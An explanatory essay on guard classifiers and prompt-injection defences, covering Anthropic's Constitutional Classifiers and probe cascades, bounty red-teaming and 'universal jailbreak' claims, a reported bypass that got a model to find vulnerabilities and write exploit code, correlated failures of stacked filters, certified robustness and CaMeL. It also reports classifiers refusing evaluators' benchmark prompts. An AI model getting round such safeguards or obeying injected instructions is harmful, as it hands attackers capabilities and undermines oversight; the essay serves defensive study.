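A company that deploys a guard classifier to millions of people can count how often it blocks them and pay skilled attackers to look for what it misses. Anthropic has published figures on both since 2025. The classifiers have improved a great deal, but some of the best-known figures measure something narrower than they appear to.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

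Blocking fewer legitimate requests can mean missing many more attacks. Suppose a classifier's scores for legitimate requests form a bell curve, and its scores for attacks form another of the same width, centred four standard deviations higher. A threshold that catches 95% of attacks then blocks about 1% of legitimate requests. Raising the threshold until it blocks only 0.05% of legitimate requests reduces the share of attacks caught to 76%. Better training could reduce both kinds of error by moving the curves further apart. If they were five standard deviations apart, the classifier could catch 96% of attacks while still blocking only 0.05% of legitimate requests.

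False alarms outnumber true ones by even more when attacks are rarer than the one in a thousand of the earlier example. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them hostile, and its classifier detects 95% of the hostile ones with a false positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier catches 95 attacks and misses five, but it also flags about 5,000 legitimate exchanges, so only one alarm in 54 is genuine. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it would raise about 38,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 400 would be genuine.

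If h is the share of exchanges that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

In the example, perfect detection would add only five true alarms to the 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 legitimate exchanges.

The harm from false alarms depends on what follows them. Five thousand interrupted replies in 10 million are a small nuisance, but 5,000 wrongful bans would be a serious problem. Waiting for several alarms from an account before banning it would avoid most of those bans. At a rate of 0.05%, an honest user who makes 1,000 exchanges sets off 0.5 false alarms on average. If the alarms were independent, fewer than one such user in 5,000 would set off five or more, while an attacker who made 100 attempts would set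 off about 95. In practice, false alarms cluster among certain users. A chemistry teacher will trigger a chemical-weapons classifier far more often than a novelist will, so repeated alarms are weaker evidence of hostility than this calculation suggests.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people without expertise from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should permit and restrict. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying controlled chemicals. Anthropic's post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard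 gas. When a new danger appears, the developers can add a rule and generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks.

A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software adds versions of these examples that are translated, reworded or written in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers give another model descriptions of known techniques, and it generates more attacks. They also add harmless requests from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary use.

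Finally, the developers train two language models on these examples, one to screen prompts and one to screen replies. The second is harder to train because its labels describe complete replies, yet it has to judge unfinished ones. After each token, it estimates

P(the complete reply is harmful | the tokens so far)

The software stops the reply as soon as this estimate exceeds the threshold, and it can't undo that decision if the rest would have been harmless. What matters in use is therefore the highest estimate so far. But training on the highest estimate from the start can be unstable, because only one token in each reply then affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues instead trained on a mixture:

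(1 − ω) × latest estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

They raised ω gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

For a later version, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful blocks. Refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, and by at most five percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Different limits would have given the same classifiers a different detection rate.

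### Tests of the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively participated. Anthropic estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so it reports the total as more than 3,000 hours.

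A program graded each reply by how much of the key information in an unguarded model's answers it contained. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. When the researchers required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question with at least half the detail, but only four did so for the hardest.

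This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result is good evidence that a very strict classifier can withstand skilled attackers for a long time, but weak evidence about any classifier with a refusal rate low enough for a company to deploy.

One reported jailbreak at first seemed to have got answers to every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

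Anthropic then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its safety training, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, an increase of 19 conversations that could be due to chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

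The prompts in this test were fixed in advance, so nobody revised them after seeing what the classifiers blocked. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported getting past 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%.

A smaller comparison suggests that the classifiers blocked far more attacks than safety training did. The researchers took a random tenth of the prompts from the prototype's red teaming and ran them against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% of the time against one with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards.

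In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 people who succeeded on at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a strategy that Anthropic judged universal.

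Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automated grader whether a reply was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers on what it found.

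### Screening the whole exchange

If a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot whether the hero dies, the reply "Yes, on the last page" gives away the ending. An output classifier that receives only the reply can't detect this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited this kind of gap in the earlier design, in which each classifier worked on its own, by eliciting replies that looked harmless without the prompt.

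The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt and reply together. This increased the compute needed for screening by 50%.

Some attacks that worked against the earlier design also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past a classifier this way may therefore receive poor instructions. But the gap between the two scores suggests other attacks might degrade the answers less.

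To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade. The first classifier uses little computing and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more computing. Since an alarm at the first stage only triggers another check, developers can set that stage's threshold low. In the final version, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic. Out of 10 million exchanges, about 550,000 would get a second check and 5,000 would end in a refusal. But the second stage never examines what the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second recognises 97% of those, the cascade catches about 95%.

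The first stage of the final version is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes a reply. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A higher z means a higher estimated probability of harm. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The theorems about external filters do not apply to the probe, because it reads the model's internals.

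Training a probe on whole exchanges creates a difficulty. An exchange that turns harmful halfway through carries the label "harmful" from its first word, including the part that is perfectly innocent. Ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertainty about every opening of that kind. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight in training that grows with the probe's own score:

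weight of token t = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_T))

Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless get little weight in training, so when a harmful exchange opens innocently, the probe learns mainly from the tokens where the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not stop a reply.

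On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time, slightly more often than they got past a small separate classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe's and classifier's mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so the two work better together than either does alone. When the probe passes an exchange to the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

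The table compares four designs. An attack is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
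| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version uses far less compute than the earlier design. The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker, because testers found so few high-risk attacks against either. If the two were equally robust, and each attempt had the same chance of finding a high-risk attack, a difference this large in the final version's favour would occur by chance about one time in seven. The classifiers also guarded different models, and the bounties and questions changed during the testing.

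The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The researchers ran the classifiers in the background and recorded which traffic the classifiers would have refused. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from 19 conversations and from classifiers trained on a different constitution. In the table, the final version refuses about a third less traffic than the earlier design and slightly more than the two designs in between.

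### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and Cunningham and colleagues report that none of them found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as a single strategy that gets the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. A strategy that worked on seven questions would not have counted, nor would eight strategies that each worked on one. The one high-risk attack in the table, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six.

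Anthropic sets the standard there because its main worry is a person without expertise who needs help with every step of a long process. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all ten steps of a process would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is a reasonable argument for caring most about universal jailbreaks, but the 0.6% figure could easily be too low. An attacker might combine several jailbreaks or look up the easier steps elsewhere, and in some processes only one step may be hard.

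A search that finds nothing also sets only a loose limit on what exists. Suppose people with the skills of these red teamers find a universal jailbreak once every H hours on average, at random moments. The chance that they find none in 1,736 hours is then

e^(−1736/H)

The public demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 1,736-hour test would find none 63% of the time. Finding none in a test of that length shows, with 95% confidence, only that it takes at least about 580 hours on average to find one.

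H also depends on who is searching. Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that got past the two-stage cascade and made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the same system, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Fable 5 before and at its release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its replies. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than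 5% of sessions.

That figure counts sessions, while the 0.05% counts single exchanges, so the hundredfold gap between them is misleading. If every session had 100 exchanges and each exchange had a 0.05% chance of triggering a classifier, 4.9% of sessions would trigger one at least once. Fable 5's classifiers also cover much more. Anthropic set them to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry, so many of the harmless requests they caught were ones it had knowingly chosen to redirect.

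The interruptions are also unevenly distributed, which an average over all sessions does not show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this affected 100% of prompts.

Before the release, outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 harmful cybersecurity requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

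The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief period of testing, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote in a post the same day that the team had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days, he wrote, it sometimes also worked for several steps of malicious activity with tools.

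Thirty known techniques all failed, so a developer who tested only against published techniques would have seen every attack blocked. But a skilled team at the institute found a new technique within hours. The team had not finished a universal jailbreak, and most attackers are less skilled than the institute's staff.

### Amazon's bypass and the export controls

The US government's order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone, followed a different discovery by researchers at Amazon. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, the order even covered Anthropic staff who were not US citizens.

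The reason for the order was unclear at first. On 13 June, the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's findings had alarmed the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE cited the same report the next day, but also connected the order with the British institute's work. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

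Anthropic then checked whether the bypass had given the researchers anything they could not have obtained elsewhere. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. The company concluded that the technique had unblocked only requests in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The comparison is persuasive about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but less informative about what the same technique might have found in other software.

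When the models returned on 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeated Anthropic's claim that the classifier it had trained in response to Amazon's report had a block rate of over 99%. That rate covers one known technique that the classifier was trained to block. It can't be compared with the 95% block rate of the 2025 classifiers, which were tested on jailbreaks that included techniques absent from their training. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

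Other claims about Fable 5 circulated on social media with much less support. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* describes posts by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. About a day after the release, Pliny posted what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, and the next day posted screenshots that appeared to show the model complying with high-risk requests. Screenshots can't show whether the model's instructions would work, how many attempts Pliny needed, or whether the same strategy worked on other requests. They may not even show whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 wrote the reply.

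On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The screenshots do not disprove this. The leaked system prompt is irrelevant because the classifiers are not meant to protect it and Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

When the government acted, the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic also described in more detail what Fable 5's classifiers should block.

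The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The first covers uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and the classifiers should always block these. "High-risk dual use" covers work such as developing exploits, which is done by criminals but also by security professionals hired to test a client's systems. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and installing security updates.

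Security testers differ from attackers in having permission, which anyone can falsely claim in a prompt. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk dual use for everyone on Fable 5, blocks a large part of low-risk dual use as a safety margin, and lets approved organisations use Mythos instead. The same difficulty arises in biology. Anthropic points out that scientists researching a treatment sometimes have to produce the dangerous compound that causes the disease. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

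The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- On how many different tasks does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody else find it?

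The sum of the scores determines the level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, it is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been very serious, but one that led to the same discovery today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner already detects it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass also offered little or nothing that other models could not provide, so it would presumably rank at or near the bottom of the scale.

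Unlike an attack success rate, the scale can show that a classifier fails often but harmlessly, or that it fails once with terrible results. But as rival models improve, the same bypass gets a lower severity score even though the classifier is no better. A developer also has an interest in finding that a jailbreak of its own model gave attackers little, so the scores would be more convincing if somebody else assigned them.

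### Later models and prompt injection

Anthropic's *system cards*, the reports that accompany its models, give newer results. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, the company widened the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers again, yet the classifiers produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. In terms of the two bell curves, either the classifiers must have become better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones, or Anthropic must have drawn the categories more carefully.

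Anthropic found that the Mythos 5.1 model itself gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's behaviour in both kinds of test, as they had for Opus 5.

Prompt injections now succeed less often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the best results yet on a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks against agents. On other such tests, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

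In its summary of the Fable 5 system card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks that adapt to the model when it runs as a coding agent, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts on each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, the agents are very hard to hijack. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and every scenario was equally difficult, an attacker with 200 tries would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

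## Combining defences, and guarantees that do not rest on a classifier

A developer whose classifier misses some attacks can add another. Suppose a service runs three classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they all miss the same attacks, the three together still miss 5%, and the extra two add only cost and delay.

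### Why filters fail together

For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of attacks that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if two equally accurate filters miss exactly the same attacks. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if ρ is 0. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples that to 0.7%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 1.7%.

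Filters' failures are likely to be somewhat correlated because developers often train filters on the same public collections of attacks, or build them from similar language models. An attack unlike anything in the shared data may fool all of them. Some attacks are also hard for any filter to recognise, regardless of its training.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested combinations of safeguards on 560 agent actions that ought to be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A list of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but pairing it with a judge cut the misses to 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors. The rules match patterns in the text of an action,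 while the judges interpret what it would do, so they tend to make different mistakes.

A filter's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a combined defence. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, adding rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

Nobody designed the actions in this test to get past the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the bad actions in a collection from a field they were not written for.

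*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model, against an automated attacker that adapted. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. It succeeded 74% of the time against the model alone and 3% of the time when one of the safeguards, a guard classifier, was added. Adding the other six lowered that to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

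The researchers then removed the guard classifier and tested the remaining six safeguards together. Attacks on the whole stack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. When the researchers attacked each safeguard separately, 47% of the requests got past all six, so stacking helped less than half as much as the separate tests suggested.

Some requests were easy to get Vicuna to answer whichever of those six safeguards was in use, and this accounted for 71% of the association between the safeguards' failures. Choosing more varied filters would not remove that part. The guard classifier's strong result also depended on the attacker. Against a different automated attack, which rewrote its own prompts, it let through 19%.

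Stacking filters can also add false positives. If three filters each block a different 1% of legitimate requests, together they block 3%. If they all block the same 1%, the total stays at 1%. A developer who chooses filters that make different mistakes in order to catch more attacks may therefore also block more legitimate requests.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When they ran the safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the prompts. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had passed every separate test. Some of the safeguards rewrite the prompt or change how the model generates its reply, which affects the others. The stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts that look harmful. No company could deploy such a system, but the result is a reason to measure false positives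 on the assembled stack, as Anthropic did for its cascade.

### Finding and repairing failures quickly

A developer can also accept that some attacks will work and try to block them before many people use them. OpenAI does this for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. It trained a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for successful ones. This automated attacker can test an idea in a simulator, see the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack. It has an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI does not show users the agent's reasoning.

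When OpenAI's attacker finds a new type of injection, the company trains the agent to resist it. It also uses the record of the attack to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. OpenAI can do the same with attacks it observes in the wild. The company reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

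Bug bounties extend the search by paying outsiders to report what they find. Anthropic's bounty programmes for its classifiers turned up several serious jailbreaks. A bounty brings in reports only from people who would rather have the reward than use or sell the attack, and they find only what they can in the time they choose to spend.

Fixing a technique works well against attacks that spread, because thousands of people can copy a public technique and one fix stops nearly all of them. Anthropic's classifier for the Amazon bypass is a fix of this kind. But an attacker needs only one working technique, and fixing one doesn't show how many others remain.

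Speed matters because each technique works until the developer fixes it. Suppose attackers find a new one every 30 days on average, at random times, and each works for three days. The chance that at least one works at any given moment is

1 − e^(−3/30)

or about 10%. If each worked for only one day, the chance would be about 3%. The clock starts when an attacker finds the technique, though, and the developer may not learn of it for months if the attacker uses it sparingly.

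A repair also comes too late for anyone the attack has already harmed. The developer cannot recall a stolen file or dangerous instructions, and it cannot repair copies of a model that people have downloaded.

### Certificates for images

Certified robustness means there is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change a classifier's answer. The standard method for images is randomised smoothing. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how much protection it gives.

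The method starts with an ordinary classifier f and a picture x. It adds random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value in x and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f gave most often.

Let p_A be the probability that f chooses this class for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it chooses the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within a distance R of the original, where

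R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, as in the formula for the sphere. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B) are 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

The proof relies on the fact that moving the picture a short way moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. However an attacker chooses a change of size d, the probability that f picks the original class cannot fall below

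Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. At a distance of 0.58 this is Φ(0), or 50%, and beyond that another class could take over. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone. In practice, software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

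A radius of 0.58 is small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by only about 0.0105 before leaving the certified region. That is 2.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a third of the change allowed in the RobustBench attacks. Moving the whole picture one pixel to the left would usually far exceed the radius, though few people would notice. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

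The certificate proves that the answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) restates the result with the condition that the smoothed classifier classifies the original picture correctly. If the classifier mistakes a horse for a ship, the same formula guarantees that it will also call every nearby picture of that horse a ship.

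### Certificates for prompts

There is no agreed measure of distance between prompts, so a certificate for text needs another way to limit the attacker. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) limits how many tokens the attacker may add to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful.

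Suppose the bookshop's filter recognises the question "How does the novel end?" as a request for a spoiler, and a customer adds up to 20 tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions has exactly those tokens missing, so it is the original question, which the filter flags. This works for any added tokens, including ones a program has optimised to fool the filter.

The guarantee takes more computation when the attacker has more freedom in where to place tokens. Take a prompt of 30 tokens, of which an attacker may have added up to five. The filter has to check six versions if the added tokens must come at the end, 141 if they can form a single block anywhere in the prompt, and 174,437 if they can be scattered freely. Kumar and colleagues name running time as the method's main limitation. Its accuracy on safe prompts also falls as it erases more tokens, because every extra version gives the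 filter another chance to raise a false alarm.

The guarantee does not cover rewording. A customer who asks whether the hero would be available for a sequel has not added tokens to the plain question, so deleting tokens will not recover it. The same is true of a translation, or of a request spread over several messages. The guarantee also does not apply if the filter fails to recognise the plain question. Like the certificate for images, this one depends on a learned classifier to judge an input correctly, and extends that judgement to a defined set of nearby inputs.

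### Limiting what injected text can do

Some guarantees against prompt injection do not depend on detecting the attack. The attacker usually wants the agent to take an action, and software outside the model can block that action.

The simplest way is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. If an office worker asks for a summary of the morning's email, the agent needs to read messages but not send them. If the software withholds the ability to send, a stranger's instruction to "Send the report to Anna" cannot get the report sent, even if the model tries to follow it. OpenAI similarly advises people to use its browser agent without logging in to websites where possible, or to log in only to those a task needs.

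*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers at organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, recommends deliberately limiting agents so that they cannot solve arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider the added security worth the lost usefulness (discussed in Willison, 2025).

When a task needs a risky action, the software can ask the user first. OpenAI's agent asks before completing a purchase or sending an email. In one popular editor, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat can read files without asking but needs approval for other actions. These requests protect users only if they read what they approve, and a user who sees the same question dozens of times a day may start to click "yes" automatically. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that even the security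 researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, is designed to give more protection with fewer questions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent's work between two language models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and decides what to do, but never receives emails, web pages or other outside text. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text but cannot use any tools.

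In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns this request into a short program:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

The privileged model writes the program before the email is opened, so nothing in the email can add a fourth step. This fixes the *control flow*, meaning which actions the agent may take and in what order.

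An attacker could still affect the data. A planted instruction might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would send the reminder there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits their restrictions, so anything derived from an untrusted email is also untrusted. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow the program to send the reminder to a known contact but require it to ask the user before using an address that came from the email.

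This comes close to a parameterised query. Ordinary software enforces the separation, which holds whatever words the attacker chooses. The guarantee still assumes that the user is honest, that the tools work as intended, and that somebody has tagged the data and written the policies correctly.

### Results and lost tasks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo with those of other defences. All the agents in the table ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The "sanitizer", a defence the researchers tested themselves, uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from outside text before the agent reads it.

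| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

The sanitizer completed more tasks than CaMeL and also stopped every attack, but its result is weaker evidence of security. The sanitizer depends on a language model recognising each injection, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak to tell good defences apart. CaMeL's design explains why the attacks on it failed, and the same explanation would apply to stronger attacks.

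CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking. Some tasks, such as the worker's checklist, cannot follow a plan made in advance because the user wants the agent to read a document and do what it says. Others fail because a policy blocks a legitimate step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced a related Microsoft design called FIDES, describes banking tasks in which reading a file makes the agent's context untrusted and so blocks a payment the user wanted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

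In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that such designs lose up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It compares a secure agent that works entirely alone with an undefended one that may do anything, whereas a careful company would make the undefended agent ask permission for every important action. They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs to finish its tasks.

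They also built Prudentia, an agent that knows the policies and plans around them. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list of ten items from an email. An ordinary design asks for approval ten times, while Prudentia can ask once whether to trust the email and then complete all ten items. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. But approving the email covers everything in it, so a user who misses a planted eleventh item has approved that too.

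Better models also reduce the loss. FIDES completed 41% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on multi-step industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests did not include data policies, which would probably have increased the loss.

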